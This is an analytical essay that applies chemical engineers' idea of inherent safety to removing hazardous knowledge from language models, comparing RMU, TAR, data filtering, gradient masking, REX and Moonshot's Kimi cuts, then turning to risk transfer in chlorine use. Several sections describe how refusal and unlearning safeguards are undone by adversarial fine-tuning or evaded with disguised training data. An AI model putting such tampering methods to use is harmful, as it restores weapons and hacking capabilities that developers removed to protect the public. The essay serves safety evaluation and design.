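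In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) train a model to make its representations of toxic and harmless text indistinguishable to a small classifier. On GPT-2 Small, average toxicity on the unwanted examples was 0.096, compared with 0.153 for RMU, and they report that the edit resisted retraining better than existing methods. Their largest model had 2 billion weights. Inferring erasure from a classifier's failure is also risky, because Deeb and Roger note that simple classifiers find little of the unlearned knowledge in RMU models that people can still jailbreak.

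Two papers from late 2026 report further improvements. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a second stage of training after RMU, which reduced recovery on WMDP after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how the training algorithm updates the weights. With this change and NPO, the edited model stayed close throughout retraining to one that had never seen the data, while models edited with RMU rebounded more.

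An edited model can also regain little knowledge after retraining because the edit damaged its general ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared edited versions of four models and found three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that regained at most about 1 percentage point, but all three had collapsed and had little general ability left. On three of the four models, the methods that looked best before retraining let the model regain the most knowledge afterward. A developer who chose a method by its initial scores could easily have picked the one that best hid the knowledge rather than one that removed it.

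### Training for tamper resistance

Developers can also try to make later retraining fail. They simulate tampering during training and adjust the weights so that the simulated attempts achieve little. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a well-known method of this kind, TAR, both for restricting weapons knowledge and for refusal training. The paper reported that TAR was the first method to withstand its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards) and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was tractable.

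Such methods have done worse in tests by outside researchers. Deeb and Roger point out that the TAR paper itself showed a weakness to one kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute. They tested another method, RepNoise, which adds noise to harmful representations. When they retrained the protected model, after a wide search over training settings, it did as well on the held-out facts as the original model did after retraining.

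*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison, subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering, with up to 40 settings for each combination of model and method. It scored, from 0 to 1, how compliant, specific and convincing the models' answers to harmful requests were. A result counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities is of little use.

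Every model reached at least 0.74 under some form of tampering, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences such as circuit breakers and TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 0.45.

Some defences worked against weaker attempts. When Hossain and colleagues limited the amount of retraining and made only 2% of its data harmful, a method called Booster lowered the score on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Every version of the two defences in that experiment scored 0.82 or more against full-strength retraining. This difference in attack strength probably explains much of the gap between developers' claims and outside results. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers on defences often report resistance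 to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether models keep refusing, so their results do not refute TAR's claim about weapons knowledge. Most of their models were also small, but the two larger ones, with 32 billion and 70 billion weights, were about as easy to tamper with. There may be theoretical obstacles too. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fundamental limits on defences that try to slow harmful retraining, and recommends cryptographic methods and changes to the model's architecture instead.

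If the knowledge were still in the weights, even perfect tamper resistance would be a passive protective layer rather than inherent safety. It would be like a reactor wall that can withstand a runaway reaction.

### Can somebody take the edit off?

AIChE defines "inherent" with a dictionary entry, existing "as an essential constituent or characteristic", and adds that the safety is built in, not added on. Some edits plainly fail this test. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) keeps the whole edit in adapters, which amount to about 0.2% of the weights in a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper presents it as an advantage that switching the adapters off leaves the original model intact. That helps a developer who handles deletion requests and may need to correct a mistake, but anyone who receives the adapters as separate files can switch them off too.

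The test is whether someone can remove the edit and still have a useful model. Merging an adapter into the weights makes the edit inseparable in the literal sense, since no separate part is left to disconnect, as there is with an alarm, but the edit may still be removable in the sense that matters for the test.

Hossain and colleagues' 10% limit makes their experiment a fair test of this, at least for refusal and circuit breakers, and every model they tried failed. RMU also fails, because retraining on some of the facts restores the others without rebuilding the model. An edit would come closer to passing if removing it damaged everything else the model could do, or if it left no hidden knowledge to recover. Lee and colleagues' model with new weights comes closest to the second case, because its weights are not a modified version of earlier ones.

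### Permanence when somebody wants the hazard back

Process engineers mostly think of permanence as lasting through wear, neglect and changes in operation. If a factory stops buying a solvent, for example, the solvent does not come back on its own. By this standard, it seems unfair to judge an edit by whether a determined person can undo it. Deeb and Roger similarly concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to access, which is a weaker condition than removing it fully.

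But inherently safer design has had to address deliberate attackers for some time. In 2006, the U.S. Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works held a hearing on whether inherently safer technology was relevant to protecting chemical sites from terrorists. Hendershot (2006) testified that inherently safer design is a philosophy that applies to any technology. In 2010, CCPS included intentional harm in its definition.

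The case for inherent safety is strongest when the threat is an attacker. An attacker can slip past a sleeping guard or sabotage a valve, but can't release chlorine from a plant that no longer stores any. An attacker who brought chlorine along would be adding a new hazard.

Recovery tests can show whether retraining an edited model teaches it a hazardous capability or releases one it still had. Deeb and Roger retrained a model on 628 facts and recovered most of another 157 that they had not supplied, so the recovered facts came from the model. Lee and colleagues measured how much faster an edited model relearns a capability than a model that never had it. If the two learn at the same speed, the retraining is teaching the edited model the capability from scratch.

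When the hazard is misuse, an edit's permanence should be judged against deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge, because the people of most concern are those who want it back. The edit is permanent enough if restoring the knowledge takes about as much work as teaching it from scratch.

For open-weight models, the choice of standard may matter less than it seems. People download these models to fine-tune them, so further training is ordinary use. Yang and colleagues found that training on harmless instructions partly reversed some edits, and Hossain and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusal. An edit that wears off in ordinary use fails the engineers' milder version of the test too, as does the inhibitor in a tank of styrene.

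### The same edit, served or downloaded

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that threats that involve changing a model's weights apply only to open-weight models, because users of closed models cannot access the weights. The same edit to the same weights can therefore count as permanent when the model is closed but not when its weights are released. Similarly, a speed limiter on a van is permanent for a customer who hires the van, but someone who buys it can have the limiter removed.

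| How people use the model | Who can change the weights | Is a reversible edit permanent? | Is it inseparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the developer's service, without fine-tuning | The developer | Yes, while the weights stay private | Yes, for users |
| Through the developer's service, with fine-tuning | The developer, and customers within set limits | Only if it survives the training that the service allows | Only within those limits |
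| As a download | Anyone | No | No |

The middle row, where a developer sells fine-tuning, is easy to overlook. The developer can inspect customers' data and test each model before deploying it, but Hossain and colleagues note that customers can disguise harmful training data to get past such checks. Yang and colleagues' results with harmless instructions suggest that honest customers could also weaken an edit by accident. The developer would have to repeat the recovery test on fine-tuned versions, since a result for the original edit would not cover them.

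These verdicts fit the CCPS definition, which ties any claim of inherent safety to a location and a population. Suppression may be enough when people can only send text to a model. Ren and colleagues similarly suggest that data protection law may require real removal, while suppressing the output may be enough for harmful knowledge.

But the served model passes because the developer controls access to the weights, not because of the edit. Users can't reverse the edit without that access, and access control is a protective layer. If someone steals the weights, or the developer later publishes them, the population will include people who can modify the model, and the edit fails at once. Passing on permanence and inseparability also doesn't make up for failing the first test. An edit like RMU may last as long as the service does, but most of the knowledge remains in the weights throughout.

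## Keeping hazardous knowledge out of the weights

RMU and circuit breakers start with a model that has already learned the hazardous material. A developer can also act earlier, by leaving that material out of pretraining or by confining what the model learns from it to one part of the model and later deleting that part. CCPS expects inherent safety to bring its largest gains early in a technology's life, before anyone has paid for the equipment. If the same is true of language models, methods that act earlier should leave less hazardous knowledge in the weights and make it harder to restore.

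### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights each. They trained some on ordinary web text and others on the same text after a filter had removed biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used 550 billion tokens for every model, so the models given filtered text got as much training as the others.

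The filter used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology. It flagged any document containing two or more of these terms, and about 92% of documents passed. The strong version of the filter discarded every flagged document. In the weak version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents during the last phase of pretraining and restored those it classified as harmless. Even the version that used the most computation added less than 1% to the total needed for training.

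On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The strong filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining, and most of these were presumably harmless too.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that a model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions by always picking the longest answer. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options.

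| Model | Multiple choice, without guessable questions | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

When the models rated each answer separately, the filtered models scored at about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, they kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from test-taking skill. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the same in a related case, where attacks on the filtered models' internal activity raised their scores on multiple choice but not on the harder test. The rest could come from knowledge that the filter missed or that the models inferred from ordinary biology.

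### 10,000 steps of further training

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the 24,453 biology papers that the filter was meant to keep out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training throughout. According to the paper, they withstood over ten times as much of it as models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

This recovery test is harsher than Deeb and Roger's because it supplies the missing knowledge, so any improvement is at least partly new learning. A second test, which used encyclopedia text unrelated to weapons, gives better evidence of what was in the weights to begin with. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, whereas circuit breakers quickly stopped working. General encyclopedia articles can't teach a model much specialist virology, so the knowledge that came back in the circuit-breaker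 models must have been there already.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. Their longest runs took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and somebody who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. The researchers expect collecting the text to be harder. Their test used a ready-made set of fairly harmless papers. Assembling a dangerous set would take more expertise, though nobody has measured how much more.

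Still, the attacker has to supply the hazardous knowledge. A model trained on filtered data meets the standard for permanence almost by construction, because it never learned that knowledge, apart from whatever the filter missed.

### Supplying the missing facts

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, while models with circuit breakers had trouble answering even with it. Combining the two defences protected better than either alone against several kinds of attack, but no model resisted when testers trained it further and also supplied the abstract.

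This result is less damaging to filtering than it sounds, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It mainly shows that a filtered model can still answer from a text it is given. A person who has found the right abstract can read it too, and O'Brien and colleagues note that a model adds little in such cases. The test did not measure whether the model could combine many papers into something the user could not have worked out, which would be more dangerous.

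The result limits what a developer can claim about filtering. Filtering reduces the knowledge a model stores but not its ability to use that knowledge when a user supplies it, so it may make little difference to an expert with a good library.

Filtering also does less to change a model's dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other groups that filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of the training data. After safety training, those groups' models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with anything from almost any text. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why filtering works against virology knowledge but not against rudeness.

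Adding false information did not help either. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then mixed the altered papers into the last phase of pretraining. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

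Filtering does well on the four tests. The model stores less hazardous knowledge, the reduction lasts, there is no separate part to remove, and no safeguard has to act when someone asks a dangerous question. The scores on separately rated answers would support calling filtering first-order, since they show no measurable hazardous knowledge left. But the multiple-choice scores don't support that label, so second-order is the safer description.

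### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied the same idea to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training because it planned to publish the weights. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

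AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) accurately describes this as reducing the model's offensive capabilities. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solved four out of five. K3.1 Pro is inherently safer with respect to hacking, in the second-order sense, than the uncut version of the same model, but it is a good deal more hazardous than K3.

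K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top. The cuts achieved so little presumably because they applied only to that later training and could not remove what K3 had already learned. The test also measures a skill rather than a set of facts. Barez and colleagues argued that a model could rebuild its knowledge of exploits from basic programming, and K3.1 Pro programs very well. It scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% scored by the leading closed model in Moonshot's comparison. Removing the rest of the hacking ability might mean removing a lot of the programming ability too.

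The cuts may also have done little to reduce the risk to the public, because an attacker can choose another model. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. But the hazard in K3.1 Pro itself is still smaller than it would have been without the cuts.

### Giving hazardous knowledge its own place

Filtering depends on labels. If a filter misses 1% of the hazardous documents, the model learns from them as it does from any others. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that tolerates some of these mistakes. Training calculates a gradient for each text, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. Normally, every text can change every weight. Gradient routing lets the developer choose which weights each text can change. The developer can therefore confine the changes from hazardous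 texts to a reserved part of the model and delete that part after training.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its biology. In each block of layers they reserved a small part, including 64 of the 4,096 units in one of its two main components. Training then followed three rules:

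- An article labelled as biology changes only the reserved weights. If a reserved weight and an ordinary one have the gradient (0.3, −0.2), training uses (0.3, 0).
- For a tenth of the other articles, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the model learns to manage without it.
- The remaining articles, some of which contain biology that the labels missed, may change any weight.

Shilov and colleagues then set the reserved weights to zero. The method tolerates missing labels because the model soon starts using the reserved weights to handle biology, so training on an unlabelled article about cells mostly changes those weights too.

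They measured how well this works on a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio of the two numbers leakage:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

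Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because an ordinary model learns fully from every document the filter misses. The method's leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If the trend continues, the method would work better on large models, but that is a long extrapolation.

Shilov and colleagues also used the Wikipedia model to compare early and late methods directly. They retrained several versions on a half-biology mixture until each predicted biology text as well as a model with nothing removed.

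| How they removed the biology | Steps to regain it | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model took seven times as long to recover as the RMU model, and as long as a model that had seen hardly any biology. This may be partly because the masked model was already slightly worse at general text. When Shilov and colleagues adjusted for this, its later recovery looked like that of the model with the lighter filter, which is still far better than RMU. Masking made training about 5% or 6% less efficient.

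These models were too small for the WMDP benchmark, so the results measure how well they predicted biology text, not whether they could help someone do something dangerous. Shilov and colleagues also expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to facts supplied in the prompt.

Selective gradient masking is second-order inherent safety for stored knowledge, provided the results hold for larger models. It isn't a separable safeguard, because the distinct part that the developer removes is the hazard itself. Someone who has only the released model therefore has no safeguard to disconnect. Someone who obtained the deleted weights could put them back, so it matters how any copies are stored.

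*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea with GRAM, which trains a core model together with auxiliary modules for different domains. Each module learns only from the batches of text the developer assigns to it. Training usually adds up the gradients from several batches before changing any weights, so GRAM has to keep the sums for different modules separate. Roland and colleagues found that the way they grouped the batches affected GRAM more than it affected the other methods they compared. They suspect that general text was diluting what each module learned about its own domain, but they have not confirmed this.

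### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

A developer who has already trained a model can still apply unlearning to it, then train a new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned one. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU.

Half of the text used for the language version was Korean, which the new model was not supposed to learn. This did little harm because the new model was copying the unlearned model's predictions, which no longer showed much knowledge of Korean. A developer who uses this method therefore doesn't need to find every hazardous document before the copying begins. But the new model can learn any capability that still shows in the unlearned model's outputs, so the result depends on how completely the unlearning suppressed it there.

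This suggests a use for methods such as RMU even if they only hide knowledge. Hiding is a poor way to protect a model whose weights other people can change, but it may be good enough for a teacher. The hidden knowledge stays in the teacher's weights, which the developer doesn't have to release.

There is a strong case that the copy has second-order inherent safety, and perhaps first-order if the teacher's outputs reveal none of the hazardous knowledge. The evidence is still limited. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Lee and colleagues tested models of at most 500 million weights, with at most 500 steps of adversarial training.

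### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to get the benefits of a reserved part without repeating the pretraining. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models. Many layers of such a model contain a large set of small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The output of the layer is

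y = Σ gᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x), summed over the K experts that the router scores highest

where x is the token's representation, Eᵢ(x) is what expert i computes from it, and gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives that expert. In the version of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 that Jin and colleagues used, each of the 40 layers has 256 experts and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on. REX then has five steps:

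1. **Adding experts.** Jin and colleagues count how often the router chooses each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In every layer they copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two. An expert that handles 9% of hazardous tokens and 2% of general ones therefore ranks above one that handles 30% of both. They also turn down the originals of the copied experts, by half for biology on Qwen3.5.
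2. **Masking gradients.** Hazardous text changes the new experts but not the original ones, and general text does the reverse. The router learns from both. While the model trains on general text, the router can't choose the new experts at all, so the original ones have to cope alone.
3. **Adding routing losses.** One loss rewards the router for sending hazardous text to the new experts. On Qwen3.5 it is proportional to max(0, 0.75 − z), where z is the share of the routing weight that the new experts receive. At a share of 0.60 the result is 0.15, and from 0.75 upwards it is 0. For general text, the penalty starts when the share rises above 0.02. A second loss keeps the new experts' scores below the cut-off for selection on general text.
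4. **Excision.** Jin and colleagues delete the new experts, along with their entries in the router.
5. **Clean-up.** They apply a light version of RMU to what remains.

REX lowered Qwen3.5's score on WMDP biology from 83.2% to 32.4%. Jin and colleagues compared it with nine unlearning methods, and the best of those that left the model usable was RMU, at 44.1%. They then fine-tuned both models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed. RMU's score rose to 78.3%, while REX's rose only to 42.8%.

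This is an impressive difference, but Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the two models in the same way. They put the new experts back into the REX model before fine-tuning and took them out again afterwards. They reason that the router keeps sending hazardous topics to those experts, so removing the experts also removes anything the model relearns about those topics. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the released model can't, because it doesn't contain the experts.

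Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the REX model without putting the experts back, which is closer to what someone who downloaded the model would do. The table shows the biology results for all three models they tested.

| WMDP biology score | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| After excision, before the clean-up | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
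| After the clean-up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| After fine-tuning with the experts, then excision | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| After fine-tuning without the experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone, before and after fine-tuning | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |

On Qwen3.5, the score was 62.9% after excision, fell to 32.4% after the clean-up, and returned to 63.0% after fine-tuning without the experts. Intern-S2 showed the same pattern. In both models, fine-tuning on ordinary instructions with no life science in them undid the whole effect of the clean-up, raising the score to about its level after excision and little further. On Gemma 4, it undid about 60% of the clean-up's effect.

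REX seems to combine two kinds of safety. The excision is a lasting design change. To check this, Jin and colleagues applied the same light RMU to the original Qwen3.5, without the excision, and fine-tuned the result. Its score rose to 78.8%, almost 16 points higher than that of the model with the excision. The clean-up is a protective layer over the knowledge that the excision missed, and it wears off in ordinary use.

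Qwen3.5 originally scored 58.2 points above guessing. Moving the knowledge and deleting the experts permanently removed 20.3 of those points (35%). The clean-up only hid another 30.5 points (52%), and the rest still showed in the score. By itself, the excision is second-order inherent safety that leaves most of the hazard in place.

### How separable is the knowledge?

REX needs a clean-up because moving hazardous knowledge into the new experts leaves some of it elsewhere in the model. According to Jin and colleagues, the original experts lose only part of this knowledge, and some of it is in weights that the relocation never changes, such as those that combine information from different tokens.

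The new experts do hold a lot of hazardous biology. Putting them back into the cleaned-up Qwen3.5 raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. On Intern-S2, deleting the same number of original experts at random barely changed the score, so the effect of deleting the new ones doesn't come just from having fewer experts. But the new experts began as copies, and the model still scored 62.9% after losing them. Much of the biology was evidently also elsewhere in the model, so REX had duplicated it as well as moved it.

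Excision also lowers performance on harmless questions. Qwen3.5's general knowledge score fell from 82.4% to 77.2% after excision and clean-up. Across the three models, biology and health subjects make up 15% of the general questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall. On Intern-S2, the REX model scored 68.2% on these subjects, while a model given only the light RMU scored 85.8%. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that excision removes knowledge whereas RMU suppresses answers, which is plausible. It also means that removing the dangerous material makes the model less useful to a medical student.

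It may still be possible to separate this knowledge, since a longer relocation, or one that also changed the shared weights, might move more of it. Removal worked better for cybersecurity than for biology. Qwen3.5 originally scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions and 28.2% after REX. Fine-tuning without the experts raised the score only to 35.9%, recovering about half the difference between the REX score and the score after excision alone. Either way, the size of the clean-up is a useful measure, because the more a developer has to hide after removing a part, the less of the hazard was in that part.

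### Is it easier to remove a hazard early?

The table applies the four tests to stored hazardous knowledge, or to hacking ability in Kimi's case. REX's excision and clean-up have separate rows because their verdicts differ.

| Method | When it acts | Absent or smaller? | Permanent? | Inseparable? | No action on demand? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before the model learns | Smaller, possibly absent for some facts | Yes, until someone supplies the texts | Yes | Yes | Second-order, close to first |
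| Kimi K3.1 Pro's cuts | Before later training | Slightly smaller | Probably, but untested | Yes | Yes | Second-order, weak |
| Selective gradient masking | While the model learns | Smaller | Yes, in small models | Yes, without the deleted part | Yes | Second-order |
| Copying into fresh weights | After unlearning | Smaller | Yes, in small models | Yes | Yes | Second-order, possibly first |
| REX's excision | After pretraining | Smaller, by about a third on Qwen3.5 | Yes, under ordinary fine-tuning | Yes, without the deleted experts | Yes | Second-order, partial |
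| REX's clean-up | After excision | Mostly not | No | No | Partly | Protective layer |

The engineers' rule mostly holds. Shilov and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest evidence for it, because they used the same model and the same retraining throughout, and the late method did worse by a factor of seven. Jin and colleagues' results also support the rule. They tried gradient masking alone, much as Shilov and colleagues use it, but on Intern-S2, which had already finished pretraining. Excision then left the biology score at 68.4%. Masking can stop hazardous text from changing the ordinary weights, but it doesn't remove what those weights already contain.

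Copying into fresh weights works well even though it comes last, because the developer is building a new model, much as a company might close an old plant and build a safer one next door. When a method acts matters less than whether the weights that people end up using ever learned the hazardous material. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the opposite case, because Moonshot filtered the text for a new round of training but kept a model that could already hack.

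The rule also concerns money, and the difference in cost here is very large. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the computing for a training run. A developer who wants the same result for a finished model has to pay for the whole run again or settle for something like REX.

Acting early requires the designer to know the hazard in advance, a drawback chemical engineers will recognise. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this problem by using WMDP biology as their definition of hazardous material, but they acknowledge that a real developer would have to decide what material is acceptable. A filter for hazardous biology does nothing about hazardous chemistry. If the developer discovers after pretraining that the filter missed a topic, removing that knowledge takes more work than filtering it out beforehand would have.

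## Where the risk goes when a capability is removed

Engineers call it risk transfer when a change lowers the risk for one group, place or stage of use and raises it for another. CCPS gives the example of a plant that can receive ten tons of a toxic gas in a single truck or in ten one-ton cylinders. People who live several miles away are safer with the cylinders, because the largest possible release is a tenth of the size and less likely to reach them at a dangerous concentration. The plant's operators are safer with the truck, because they connect and disconnect one container instead of ten.

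Suppose every connection carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of releasing everything in the container. Delivering ten tons of gas by truck then carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a ten-ton release, while delivering it in one-ton cylinders carries about a 10 in 10,000 chance of a one-ton release. The average amount released is the same. But an operator standing at the valve is about ten times as likely to face a leak with the cylinders, while distant neighbours may never notice a one-ton release. The truck is therefore safer for the operator and the cylinders are safer for the neighbours, so we can't choose between them by comparing averages alone.

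### From chlorine to bleach

Many water utilities disinfect with chlorine gas, which is toxic enough that armies have used it as a weapon. A utility that switches to liquid bleach (sodium hypochlorite) no longer keeps a stock of gas that could leak over the town. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *More Than 550 Utilities Now Using Potentially Safer Chemicals*, the Center for American Progress, an advocacy organisation, estimated in 2010 that such changes had made about 40 million nearby residents safer.

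But manufacturers commonly make bleach from chlorine gas, so somebody still has to store the gas. In Scientific American's *Debate Rises on Whether to Ban Chlorine*, David Cynamon complains that when a utility buys bleach, "the risk is just being passed along" to the bleach plant. Cynamon chaired a company that planned to make chlorine on site from salt, which gave him a commercial interest in making this argument, but the figures support it.

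Smith-Hams (2016), in *Chlorine Bleach Plants Needlessly Endanger Millions*, counted 86 US bleach plants that used chlorine gas in bulk. The gas often arrived in 90-ton railcars, which could stand unattended on the tracks outside. About 63.8 million people lived within range of a worst-case release from at least one plant. That figure counts everyone in range and doesn't forecast casualties, since the wind would carry a cloud over only part of the area. Smith-Hams was writing for Greenpeace, which wanted to eliminate the railcars, but the list of plants comes from risk plans that the companies had filed with EPA.

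The bleach company Clorox shows how hard it can be to trace a transfer of risk. Between 2009 and 2012 it stopped using chlorine railcars at seven US sites, which had 13.6 million people in their danger zones, and began buying high-strength bleach from other companies. Smith-Hams reports that Clorox refused to say whether those suppliers made the bleach from salt without storing much chlorine or had railcars of their own.

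Bleach also requires more deliveries. It is only about 14% chlorine, so a utility needs roughly seven tons of it to replace one ton of gas. EPA's *Sodium Hypochlorite Supply Chain* (2023) gives it a shelf life of one month, so a utility cannot build up a large reserve. The report rates the risk of a supply disruption as moderate to high. In a magazine article, the chemical engineer Daniel Crowl explains that if a plant needs more of a milder material, more trucks have to bring it, and the people along their routes face more risk.

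Deliveries can go wrong at the plant too. The Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Releases Final Report into Chemical Release at MGPI Industries* (2018) describes an accident at a plant in Atchison, Kansas, that made spirits and wheat products. In October 2016 a tanker unloaded sulphuric acid into a tank of bleach by mistake. The reaction produced a cloud containing chlorine that drifted into the community, so a plant can release chlorine without storing it as a gas.

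Making bleach from salt, water and electricity avoids much of this transfer, because the plant can produce chlorine as it needs it. The owner of one such company told Scientific American that such a plant could cost about $30 million, compared with $2 million or less for one that buys the gas. In California, K2 Pure Solutions built a pipeline to supply a Dow chemical plant with chlorine on demand. The pipeline replaced long-distance rail deliveries, although Dow still stored some of the gas.

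Replacing chlorine gas with bleach at a water utility is inherently safer for its neighbors with respect to a large gas release. Whether it is safer for the country depends on how the supplier makes the bleach. Either way, the utility has removed its own hazard, but it can claim credit only for making its neighbors safer.

### Do mandates just move risk around?

One of the main arguments against making inherently safer design compulsory is that it can transfer risk. A 2024 US rule required some refineries and chemical plants to adopt an inherently safer design, a passive measure or an equivalent combination of other measures. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) proposes to repeal that requirement. The agency argues that substituting a chemical or redesigning a process can introduce hazards that nobody recognises during the evaluation. It adds that the best option can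 depend on whether the threat is human error, a natural disaster or sabotage.

EPA also doubts that the benefits justify the cost. It estimates that the measures would cost $168.7 million a year, while accidents at the affected plants cost an average of $277.6 million a year from 2014 to 2023. The measures would have to prevent about 60% of those losses to pay for themselves, and EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would. It also found that six of 43 refineries using hydrogen fluoride accounted for 89% of that group's accident costs, and concluded that most of the others were managing the risk well.

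This argument is reasonable for ordinary accidents but weaker for disasters. We can learn little from ten years of losses about a release so rare that none occurred in that time, and EPA's totals leave out some kinds of damage that it could not price. Inherently safer design is most valuable when the other safeguards fail together. At a Philadelphia refinery in 2019, a corroded pipe ruptured and released propane and hydrofluoric acid (hydrogen fluoride in water). According to the Chemical Safety Board (2022), the accident damaged the water system meant to suppress the acid.

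The board recommended that EPA require refineries with such units to analyse safer alternatives every five years. Sulphuric acid, which some refineries already use, could still burn workers, but Materials Performance's *Final Report Issued on 2019 Refinery Fire, Explosion in Philadelphia* (2023) notes that it stays liquid when it escapes, so it does not threaten neighbours in the same way. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes EPA's changes, still described them as proposed in September 2026 in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*.

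Advocates of the mandates reply that engineers already know how to handle risk transfers. Legal Planet's *An Ounce of Prevention*, a post by a UCLA law faculty member who supported such rules, calls the problem of trade-offs "largely" a red herring. Standard methods for reviewing inherently safer options explicitly account for trade-offs, and anyone choosing between designs has to weigh different kinds of hazards anyway. A formal review at least makes people state which hazards they care about most. The post also notes that laws can require only feasible changes, as those in New Jersey and Contra Costa County do.

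The advocates have the better argument about trade-offs engineers can see, such as extra deliveries of bleach. Their argument is weaker for hazards nobody has noticed, but any change to a plant can create those, as the bypass at Flixborough did. Risk transfer is therefore a reason to examine a wider area before making a change, not to leave the original hazard in place.

### When a transfer defeats the claim

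With language models too, a developer may have made the edited model inherently safer even if removing a capability creates a different hazard or moves the original one to another system. But the developer has to narrow the claim, as CCPS requires, by specifying the hazard, the alternative and the people it covers. The claim fails if the named hazard returns to the same system and endangers the same people.

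The table lists five possible transfers of risk, assuming the removal works. "Measured" means researchers have observed the effect in tests, though not necessarily harm to people.

| Where the risk may go | Who gains | Who bears the new risk | Evidence | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt, search and tools | The public, against people who lack the information | Whoever must filter the inputs, and the public if nobody does | Measured for text in the prompt, conjectured for search and tools | Narrows it to knowledge in the weights |
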